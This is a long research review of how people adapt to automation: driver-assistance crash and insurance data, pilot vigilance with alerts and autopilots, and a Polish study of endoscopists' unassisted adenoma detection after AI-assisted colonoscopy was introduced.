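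A monitor that added up glances away from the road would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again. The European test criteria that NTSB cites require a monitor to respond once a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and this driver looked away for at least 14. It is less certain that another warning would have kept his eyes on the road, since he had already received two.

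NTSB also recommends that Level 2 cars record how their automation and warnings were working, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB called. Official counts therefore probably miss some crashes involving partial automation.

### Lost vigilance or chosen risk?

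Drivers choose much of what they do with their freed attention, such as using a phone or eating. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and they believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. This is risk compensation, because they were more willing to do other things when they expected the automation to keep the car in its lane and away from other vehicles, which it does most of the time.

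There is much less evidence that drivers use the system to go faster. The UK review mentions one study in which speeding was more common in Level 2 cars. The data from Philadelphia suggest that the driver was speeding anyway. Going faster also has less appeal when the car is doing the driving, because the driver can use the travel time for something else.

But drivers' choices about where to direct their attention don't explain all the effects of partial automation. In a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues, which the UK review describes, drivers using partial automation became worse at telling safely stopped vehicles from hazardous ones as the drive went on. Their false alarms also increased, while those of drivers without automation decreased. The drivers using automation had no obvious reason to do worse on purpose. In research by Victor and colleagues, which NTSB cites, some drivers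 whom an eye-tracking camera would have rated as attentive saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it.

NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance contributed to both BlueCruise crashes. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash, where the driver appeared sober, knew the car and had a clear view of the road. But people look at navigation screens when they drive manually too, and investigators cannot know how he would have behaved without BlueCruise. Without lane centering, the car would probably have drifted during a five-second glance at 75 mph, and the drift would have drawn his attention back to the road. He chose each glance at the screen, but he probably never decided to spend half of the 30 seconds before the crash looking away.

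The Philadelphia crash shows clearer signs of deliberate risk-taking. NTSB infers that the driver held the phone at the top of the steering wheel to avoid the warnings. If so, this was displacement, since she moved the distraction to where the camera couldn't recognize it. The timing is consistent with that, as the car warned her 26 seconds before the crash and recorded her eyes as back on the road three seconds after the warning. But the top of the wheel is also a convenient place to hold a phone while partly watching traffic.

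Chosen distraction is the best-documented response to partial automation, partly because phones and hands are easy to see on video. Lost vigilance is harder to observe and may be more common than the studies suggest. The two can reinforce each other. Each uneventful mile makes watching the road seem less necessary, so drivers pick up their phones more readily. While looking at their phones, they notice fewer of the moments when the system performs poorly.

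Warnings and lockouts can discourage phone use but may do little for a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. To measure this kind of inattention, researchers would have to stage an unexpected hazard for drivers who had used partial automation for weeks and had their eyes on the road, and compare their reactions with those of people driving manually.

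## Do driver assistance systems still reduce crashes once drivers have adapted?

Watching drivers' eyes and hands shows how they adapt to a system, but not whether they end up safer. Crash and insurance records help answer that question because they cover cars whose owners have often had years to get used to the technology. The totals therefore include the effects of any phone use, speeding or tailgating that the technology encouraged, but they cannot separate those effects from its benefit. If a system would prevent 30% of crashes with no change in driver behavior, but riskier driving cancels a third of that reduction, its records look the same as those of a system that prevents 20% and does not change behavior.

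Most systems that act only in an emergency have reduced crashes, some by a lot. For systems that drive continuously, researchers have found little benefit beyond that of the emergency systems in the same cars.

### Systems that act only in an emergency

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent, usually after a warning. The largest evaluation is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US government.

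PARTS didn't know how far each car had traveled, so it compared how often cars hit the car ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Automatic braking should reduce only the first kind of crash. After adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles, PARTS found that cars with the system hit the car ahead 49% less often, relative to how often they were hit, than cars without it. The reduction was 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the reduction was smaller for the most severe crashes because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the brakes can't fully make up for.

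This method would exaggerate the benefit if cars that brake harder are hit from behind more often, as happened with anti-lock brakes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) avoided this problem by counting crashes per mile. It also found a 49% reduction, for Nissan Rogues on highways, but with a much wider margin of error.

PARTS doesn't forecast how many crashes automatic braking would prevent if drivers' behavior stayed the same, so Evans's *f* can't be calculated from its data. But *f* can't be lower than −0.51, because the actual reduction in rear-end crashes was 49% and no system can prevent more than 100% of them. The reduction also grew from 45.5% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in cars from 2021–2023, so any growth in drivers' reliance on automatic braking was too small to cancel the improvements in the technology.

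Drivers could still have become less careful in ways that cause other kinds of crash. Insurance claims are a broader test because they cover crashes of all types. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, analyzed claims for Mazdas with different packages of features. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years and adjusts for the model, the driver's age and other factors. The table shows how claims for damage to other people's property differed from those for Mazdas with none of the packages.

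| Package | Change in claims |
|---|---|
| A: automatic braking and collision warning | −13% |
| B: A plus adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and automatic high beams | −16% |
| C: B plus steering that corrects drift out of the lane | −19% |
| D: C with braking that also detects pedestrians | −30% |
| E: D plus an alert for tired or distracted drivers | −23% |
| F: E plus automatic braking in reverse | −39% |

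According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the larger packages also came with newer versions of the older features. The difference between two rows therefore does not isolate what one feature adds. The attention alert brought no visible benefit, perhaps because it works only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph. A feature also cannot help drivers who turn it off. Mazdas that displayed speed limits and warned of speeding had 6% more property damage claims, and HLDI cites a study in which most drivers with this feature had silenced the warning.

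Mazdas with packages A, B and C had more of the most expensive claims for damage to the insured car itself. Drivers compensating by going faster could produce this result, but so could the high price of replacing sensors. Claims for damage to other people's property are a better test of compensation, because those repairs don't include the Mazda's own sensors. These claims fell at every level of cost, so faster driving is an unlikely explanation.

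Newer data from another carmaker, General Motors (GM), also show large reductions in crashes. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI, 2026) worked with GM to match about 12 million GM vehicles to police reports from 18 states. According to GM (2026), rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 57% and road departures by 15%.

PARTS found a much smaller effect on road departures. Cars that could steer back into the lane, but did not center themselves continuously, had 5.3% fewer of these crashes. Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026), in *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies*, cite an estimate that such systems could prevent 28% to 32% of US road-departure crashes. If that is the expected reduction, *f* is about −0.8, which would mean that changes in drivers' behavior had offset most of the benefit.

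But Cicchino cites research in which only about half of drivers kept the system on. Halving the expected gain to account for this brings *f* to about −0.65. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, adds that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and that the sensors work poorly with snow and faded markings. If the forecast didn't allow enough for these cases, it was too high, and even −0.65 overstates how much of the benefit drivers lost by adapting.

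### BMWs and Nissans with partial automation

Partial automation could prevent crashes that the emergency systems don't. Adaptive cruise control keeps a longer gap than many drivers would, and lane centering can stop a car from drifting. But when HLDI examined claims for BMWs and Nissan Rogues in 2021, it found no significant benefit from partial automation beyond that of the other features. The data didn't include the type of road, so parking-lot bumps and other low-speed crashes could have hidden a benefit on highways.

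Cicchino studied the same models using police reports from 17 states. She selected the crashes that partial automation might prevent, namely those in which the car ran into the one ahead, left the road or sideswiped a car going the same way. She excluded cars that were changing lanes, merging or turning from the road-departure and sideswipe groups to focus on unintended drift. She then counted crashes per mile on interstates and similar highways, where drivers mostly use these systems.

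The relevant comparison is between cars with partial automation and cars with only the matching emergency system. Comparing them with cars that have neither would count the benefit of the emergency brakes as a benefit of partial automation. As a check, Cicchino repeated the analysis for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the automation.

| Cars with partial automation | Highways (95% confidence interval) | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (95% confidence interval) |
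|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Nissan, lane-departure crashes | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |
| BMW, lane-departure crashes | −11% (−32% to +17%) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes on highways than cars without it, but the relative difference was even larger on slow roads, where the system was probably off. Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. If that other factor has the same effect on both kinds of road, the system had no benefit on highways and may even have raised the rate of rear-end crashes there. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show harm, because the highway figure for rear-end crashes is based on only 73 crashes by Rogues with the system.

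Better headlights may help explain why Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer lane-departure crashes. According to IIHS (2024), these cars were more likely to have such headlights, and the difference in crashes was largest in the dark. But IIHS estimates that the headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, while Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes on dark highways. Buyers who chose the optional system may also have been more careful drivers.

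Cicchino left out rear-end crashes for the BMWs because those with adaptive cruise control also had a better automatic braking system, which used a camera as well as radar. The better braking, rather than adaptive cruise control, could also explain why HLDI had earlier found property damage claims 25% lower for BMWs with both features, but 13% lower for those with automatic braking alone.

### Later evidence on lane centering

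PARTS has since done a much larger test, and its results agree with Cicchino's. Cars with lane centering had 4% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system, and cars with lane keeping but no centering had 5% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 11% and 9%. The differences between the two groups are too small to show that centering either helps or harms.

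These estimates also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw counts from PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), cars with lane centering had about 14 road departures for every 100 times they were rear-ended, compared with about 23 for cars without any lane system. Adjusting for the age of the car, the driver and other factors reduces the difference from 40% to 4%. A modest error in those adjustments could hide a real benefit of several percentage points or produce a false one.

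That study, from January 2025, also found that lane centering did worst on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers should use it most. Drivers may have paid less attention or driven faster, which could explain this, but PARTS called the pattern unintuitive and urged caution. In November, PARTS analyzed nearly the same data with two more control variables, and speed limits no longer made a detectable difference.

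Nothing since then has overturned these findings. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2026, examines the conditions in which equipped cars crash but doesn't estimate overall effectiveness. Mueller, who studies these systems at IIHS, writes of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety". Sekadakis and colleagues view adaptive cruise control more favorably, citing a 2025 publication that credits it with reducing the risk of rear-end collisions. The cars that Cicchino studied had early versions of these systems, and newer versions may do better.

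### Speed with adaptive cruise control

The most direct evidence that drivers take more risk is the speed they choose. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 40 Boston-area drivers who borrowed cars for about four weeks. Some drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and others drove a Volvo that also had lane centering. In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 77% when people drove manually, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% with both systems.

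The increase in speed was much smaller. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, a summary of the research, reports that speeding drivers averaged 6.1 mph over the limit when driving manually, 7.0 mph with adaptive cruise control and 7.1 mph with lane centering. Part of the jump from 77% to 95% could reflect steadier driving. Someone who aims for 3 mph over the limit will sometimes drop below the limit when controlling the pedal, but cruise control holds the speed.

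The difference was greatest where the limit was 55 mph, at a little over 1 mph. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) estimates that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, if nothing else changes. But the system also keeps a longer gap than most drivers and slows earlier. These effects would have to prevent about 9% of fatal crashes to offset the extra speed. IIHS doesn't forecast how many they would prevent, so *f* can't be calculated.

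Drivers may set a higher speed because they feel protected, which would be risk compensation, or they may overshoot because the buttons in both cars changed the speed in steps of 5 mph. Either way, the extra speed offsets some of the benefit.

LeBlanc (2024), in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, found that drivers of General Motors cars did not go notably faster in free-flowing traffic when using Super Cruise, a partial automation system. However, the driving used for comparison included driving with ordinary adaptive cruise control, so the study could miss a speed increase that both systems cause. With Super Cruise on, drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often and were less likely to brake hard.

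### Why partial automation shows so little benefit

Low use could hide a substantial benefit or harm. In one trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's system on for an average of only 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. In another, 28% of cars with Super Cruise never used it at all. If a system prevented 30% of the relevant crashes while on, but drivers used it for 20% of their highway miles, the total would fall by only about 6%. Cicchino's study could not have detected a change that small in either direction. Automatic braking doesn't have this problem, because it was switched on in 93% of cars in a 2023 survey that Mueller reports.

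Overlap with emergency systems is a good explanation for why partial automation might not further reduce rear-end crashes. Automatic braking already prevents about half of them, and partial automation relies on similar sensors, so it may fail in many of the same situations. The explanation is weaker for lane departure crashes, because emergency lane keeping prevents few of them, which leaves many for lane centering to prevent.

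Differences between buyers probably don't explain why partial automation showed no benefit in the Nissans. Owners who had it had fewer crashes even where they seldom used it, so their habits would make the system look better than it is. The BMW figures are too uncertain to settle the question for those cars.

Drivers paying less attention could cancel the benefit of steadier steering and longer following distances. Drivers look away more with partial automation on, and the BlueCruise crashes show how serious the consequences can be. But we can't tell how often this leads to crashes from totals that don't separate crashes with the system on from those with it off.

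Records of how much drivers use the system would help researchers tell whether low use is hiding a benefit or inattention is canceling it. If low use is the reason, cars whose drivers have the system on for most of their highway miles should have clearly fewer crashes than cars whose drivers seldom use it. Heavy users should do no better than light users, and might do worse, if the reason is inattention. Researchers would have to account for the roads people drive on and how safely they drove before they had the system, because heavy users are unlikely to be typical drivers.

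## Do pilots watch less when alerts and automation watch for them?

Aviation researchers can put working airline pilots in a full simulator, ask what they are thinking about and record what they miss. This lets them study attention more directly than crash records do. Most of their evidence concerns conventional automation, such as autopilots, altitude alerts and flight management computers, which follow rules that engineers wrote, so it applies to machine learning only by analogy.

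### Alerts as the primary cue

*Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) describes how an airline crew changes altitude. The controller radios a new altitude, and the pilot who isn't flying reads it back so that the controller can catch any mistake. One of the pilots then enters the new altitude in the altitude alerter. The pilot who isn't flying typically calls out when there are 1,000 feet to go. In Boeing aircraft such as the 757, an alert follows with 900 feet to go, and the alerter warns the crew again if they later stray a few hundred feet from the target. Mistakes matter because controllers often separate aircraft by as little as 1,000 feet of altitude.

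The alerter should be a backup for pilots who are following the altimeter themselves. Wiener and Curry raised, as a question for research, when operators begin to rely on such devices as their primary warning and whether that is sound. Wiener's *Intervention Strategies* (1993) reprinted a pilot's report that may show this reliance.

A commuter crew leaving Atlanta was cleared to climb to 4,000 feet and expected to climb to 10,000 later. The captain was flying, and the first officer was writing down departure times. They were passing 5,000 feet when the controller asked for their altitude. Their aircraft had no altitude alerter, but the captain had recently been a first officer on one that did. The first officer believed the captain had "subconsciously become dependent on that device".

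The captain may have misheard. In a second report on the incident, apparently the captain's, the pilot recalled climbing to 10,000 feet, believing that was the clearance. An alerter set to 10,000 would not have sounded at 4,000, though entering the number might have exposed the misunderstanding. Crews also missed altitudes before they had alerters to depend on, which is why airlines adopted the device. Wiener includes another report in which a crew without an alerter flew 2,000 feet past their altitude while both pilots tracked a thunderstorm on radar.

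The timing of the callout would be better evidence of dependence. A pilot who says "one thousand to go" before the alert must have been following the altimeter, while one who regularly says it just afterwards is probably waiting for the alert. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute, only three seconds separate the two callouts, so researchers would need recordings to tell them apart.

An alert can also become the primary cue because the crew has no time to check it. In Denver in 1976, a DC-9 was about to lift off at roughly 150 knots when its stall warning went off. The airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before. They aborted the takeoff anyway and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. The warning was false, but Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had to believe it. Following the alert was reasonable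 under time pressure and needn't mean the pilots were less vigilant.

Relying on a warning system is most dangerous when the system fails silently, because the crew can take silence to mean that all is well. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed on takeoff from Detroit in 1987. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. A recorded voice should have warned them, but the warning system failed to activate, for reasons that remained unknown. Wiener, who testified at the public hearing, describes a complex chain of causes. The crew's own checks and the backup both failed, but the crash isn't evidence that the crew had relaxed because they had a backup.

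Alerts can still prevent far more accidents than complacency causes. The ground proximity warning system, which warns crews that they are about to hit the ground, became mandatory in the US in the 1970s. Early versions gave many false alarms, but Wiener cites research showing that crashes in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground fell dramatically in countries that required the system, and virtually disappeared in the US. Other measures may have contributed, such as the US ban on nonessential cockpit conversation below 10,000 feet.

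### Constant reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people miss more failures when automation behaves consistently. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target centered and moved fuel between tanks, while automation monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the automation missed.

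*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the study's two experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the automation's reliability was constant, with 14 faults caught in every block for half of the participants and nine for the other half. For the second group, the number caught alternated between 14 and nine. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups. Participants had ten seconds to catch each fault that the automation missed.

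In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly in how many automation failures they caught. After that, the group with variable automation caught more, reaching over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they monitored the gauges without help. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

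In the 1993 results, people who had only the gauges to monitor caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Constant reliability seems to encourage complacency mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as they usually do in a cockpit.

Whether the automation caught 14 faults or nine made no detectable difference within the constant group. This does not support Wiener and Curry's suspicion that moderately reliable equipment is the most dangerous. But each subgroup probably had only about six people, and both levels of reliability are far below what an airline would accept.

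The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated. Participants may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Real failures are also much rarer than two in ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance in a total failure if the automation were 99% reliable, but they did not test that in their experiment.

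In a companion experiment, having the computer take over the joystick task freed people's attention, and they monitored the gauges more accurately, though this benefit faded with practice. When they took the joystick task back after ten minutes, they performed it as well as before. But they supervised the automation less well. When asked afterwards, they reported half of the deviations it had made in the joystick task and a quarter of those in fuel management, though they may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them.

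### What pilots think about while the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied how airline pilots use this freed attention. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a NASA simulator. They had to cross two points at set altitudes, one of them also at a set speed. The flight computer steered the aircraft along the route. Pilots could let it manage the descent too, or choose the altitudes and speeds themselves and decide when to start descending.

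Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, wider flight matters such as planning ahead, or something unrelated, such as dinner. The 144 answers varied with what the pilots were doing and how well the flight was going.

| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Wider flight matters | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
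| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the required altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Adjusting the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots using more automation thought ahead more, as its designers had hoped, and didn't daydream more. Unrelated thoughts became common when the flight was going well or the pilot had nothing to adjust. The comparison between levels of automation is weak because pilots chose the level themselves and gave only 24 answers at the lower one. Even that level was highly automated, so the experiment can't show how often pilots' minds would wander if they flew by hand.

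Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots are disciplined about when they let their minds wander. They turn their attention back to the flight when something goes wrong, but only if they notice it. Wiener and Curry note that autopilots can disengage so gently that nobody realizes. In one case they cite, the autopilot of a Pan Am Boeing 707 disengaged unnoticed while cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

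The pilots knew researchers were evaluating them on a short, demanding arrival, so their minds probably wander more on a long, quiet flight. UC Santa Barbara describes later work by the same researchers in which pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time and often missed events as a result. Other duties, such as talking to controllers, also made them miss events. Giving pilots more to do may therefore reduce daydreaming without improving their monitoring.

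### Which flying skills fade

Pilots who follow along while the automation flies practice some of the skills they would need without it. In the same NASA simulator, researchers gave 16 airline pilots progressively less help. All had trained extensively in flying by hand from basic instruments, but only two still practiced it even occasionally.

The researchers judged the pilots' basic control skills to be still largely intact. Without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they went off course on only one of 48 arrival assignments. They did worse at controlling speed, especially in the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

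The pilots had much more trouble working out where they were and what came next. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

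The researchers also disabled the warnings for failed instruments and then gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. Although every pilot remarked that something was wrong, twelve left their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters.

The test was unassisted but measured the pilots only once, so nobody can tell how much skill they had lost or how often pilots who use radio beacons every day would make the same mistakes. None of the 16 still practiced with the beacons, so deskilling is a plausible explanation. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors, perhaps because they had stopped following what the computer was doing on ordinary flights. But with only 16 pilots, the link could have other causes, such as tiredness.

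Pilots who occasionally switch off the autopilot, as some crews already did in 1980, mainly practice the skills that seem to last anyway. To maintain their other skills, they would also need to navigate without the flight computer, or at least predict its next step.

### Second pilots, training and confidential reports

Airliners, unlike cars, have a second trained person whose job includes checking the first. That safeguard failed in Rochester, New York, in 1978, when a jet crossed the start of the runway at 184 knots, 61 knots too fast, and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person. The ground proximity warning had gone off three times during the approach. The NTSB blamed the captain's complete lack of awareness of airspeed and descent rate, and found that the copilot had contributed by not calling out the deviations.

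As with a person and an AI system, a second pilot helps less when the two pilots tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses 5% of altitude errors. If their lapses are unrelated, the pair misses only 0.25%. Now suppose something distracts both pilots 4% of the time and they miss every error while distracted. Each pilot can still miss 5% overall, but the pair now misses about 4%. Palmer and colleagues found that cockpit cross-checks broke down in this way when distractions or other duties kept people from doing them, as with the crew tracking the thunderstorm.

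General training seems to offer limited protection against complacency and automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts too and that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Better knowledge of the equipment could still reduce errors caused by misunderstanding it. According to Flight Safety Foundation, pilots showed inadequate knowledge of the autopilot or related systems on about 42% of a selected set of flights, though those flights may not be typical of airline flying.

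Specific habits look more promising than general warnings to stay alert. Casner and Schooler cite an experiment in which advanced navigation equipment reduced pilots' awareness, and even perfunctory conversation between them about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss. Talking probably helped because a pilot has to look at the route to talk about it.

Confidential reporting can reveal problems that instruments don't record. In the US, pilots can report their mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and the regulator gives them limited immunity from penalties. Researchers learned this way about the first officer's suspicion about the altitude alerter, which no flight recorder could have captured. But the reports are voluntary, so they don't show how common a problem is, and pilots can't report a lapse they never noticed.

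### Coaching captains to save fuel

Airlines also coach pilots using data from their flights. In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads flight recordings and uses software to search them for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Safety staff look for patterns across the fleet and may discuss an event with the crew, often under an agreement that protects pilots' identities. This resembles truck telematics, but the feedback usually comes after the flight. The recordings show what the aircraft and its controls did, but not whether anyone was checking the altimeter.

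Virgin Atlantic used flight data for a different purpose, to test ways of getting its captains to save fuel (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2019, *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*). The eight-month field experiment involved 335 captains and more than 40,000 flights, according to J-PAL's *Managerial Practices for Improved Productivity of Skilled Workers in the UK*.

A research summary, *The impact of management practices on employee productivity*, describes an experiment that randomly assigned airline captains to four groups. Captains in the control group knew only that the airline was monitoring their fuel use. A second group also received information about their recent performance. A third had personal targets, set 25 percentage points above what each captain had achieved before the experiment. For captains in the fourth group, a charity of their choice received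 £10 for each target they met in a month.

Feedback alone improved fuel efficiency moderately. The Marketing Society's *Nudging pilots to use less fuel* reports that adding targets had the largest effect, improving various measures by 9% to 20%, and that the charity payments added nothing further. Captains became more efficient before, during and after flights. The researchers estimated that the three programs saved between 266 and 704 metric tons of fuel, an average of about 7 to 18 kg per flight, which is a tiny share of what a long-haul flight burns.

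The control group also improved considerably once captains learned they were being monitored, so comparing the groups may understate the benefit, as in the truck fleet with cameras. But the experiment had no unmonitored group, so it can't rule out that changes in season or routes also contributed. The savings estimate covers only the eight months of the experiment, so it doesn't show whether captains kept their new habits without the feedback.

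Fuel savings also can't show whether flights became more or less safe. Taxiing more efficiently may add little risk, but a captain could also save fuel by carrying less in reserve, leaving a smaller margin if the aircraft had to divert. That would not be risk compensation, and neither was truckers driving faster when electronic logs limited their hours. To detect risk compensation, the airline would have to compare the groups on reserve fuel at landing, rushed approaches and other safety measures that did not count toward the targets.

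### From fixed alerts to machine learning

Neither the Virgin Atlantic experiment nor the simulator studies involved an AI coach, so they don't test whether pilots would take more risks or check their instruments less if they had one.

Some newer experiments use automation that adapts to the pilot. In one, 24 US Army pilots did several simulated flight tasks at once, and the system offered help based on a model of their workload. The display explained what the automation was doing and why in only some sessions. The researchers also varied whether handing over a task was optional or required. They measured workload, awareness and trust, which could reveal an early loss of attention, but each pilot flew only four sessions, too few to show what habits they would form over months.

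Hedlund's conditions suggest that pilots' response will depend on when the AI gives its advice. A review after landing should produce little risk compensation, much like a driving score. A live warning that an approach is becoming too fast could lead pilots to check their speed less often, as an altitude alert might with altitude. Airline procedures and flight data monitoring limit how much pilots can change the way they fly, so if they compensate, they are more likely to pay less attention than to fly more boldly.

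Machine learning could also make misplaced reliance harder to correct. An altitude alerter that triggers 900 feet before the target altitude follows a rule that pilots can learn and check. A model trained on thousands of flights may have no simple rule that its designers could put in a manual. In 1980, Wiener and Curry worried about "smart" alerts that would suppress obvious false alarms and rank the rest by importance. They asked whether the logic would become too complex for pilots to check, leading to overreliance, and whether pilots would recognize when the system had ranked a warning wrongly.

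## Do clinicians look less carefully when AI also reads the image?

Most cockpit automation follows fixed rules, but many endoscopists and radiologists already search with the help of machine learning. Researchers can switch the software off and count what clinicians find without it. At four Polish colonoscopy centers, that count fell by about a fifth within months of the centers introducing AI, though it is far from certain that AI was the cause.

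### What the software does

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp. Mammography software works similarly on still images and may also give the whole examination a score.

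The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to have fewer cancers later. But a tiny adenoma counts the same as a large one, and finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise the rate.

In most randomized trials, endoscopists find adenomas in a larger share of patients when they use AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which they found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. The gain was smaller for advanced growths, which they found in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without it.

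### The drop in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their centers installed AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, which switched it on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before installation with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after installation, while the endoscopists were getting used to the software.

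| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Detection fell at all four centers, though the size of the drop varied a lot.

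A randomized trial had found that this software raised adenoma detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed in Poland, endoscopists using it should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients, but they found them in only 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the software was on or off. The endoscopists may have become less careful in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

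### Did AI cause it?

The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. That could have lowered the detection rate, since endoscopists in this study found adenomas in 35.6% of people aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger people. More of the later patients were also men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 hardly changed the result. But a single cutoff at 60 misses many differences in age, and for more than a third of the patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy.

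A change in national policy also makes the comparison harder. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may also have been working faster, although their total workload didn't necessarily rise, because screening had stopped. Data on inspection times would help settle this, but the researchers didn't have them.

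Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not. If staff booked some kinds of patients on particular days, the AI-off group would not represent all the later patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also raises seasonal variation, since the first period began in September and the second ended in March.

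The fall was concentrated in a few people. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's drop could easily be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later unassisted examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the shortfall. A local change at one or two centers could therefore have produced much of the result. Regression to the mean could help explain why rates fell furthest at the centers that started highest, but it explains the overall fall only if the first period was unusually good.

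Among patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.91 adenomas before AI and 1.92 after. If they had begun to overlook more adenomas, they should have found fewer in patients who had several. The result therefore fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the endoscopists' care, but the estimate is too imprecise to decide between them.

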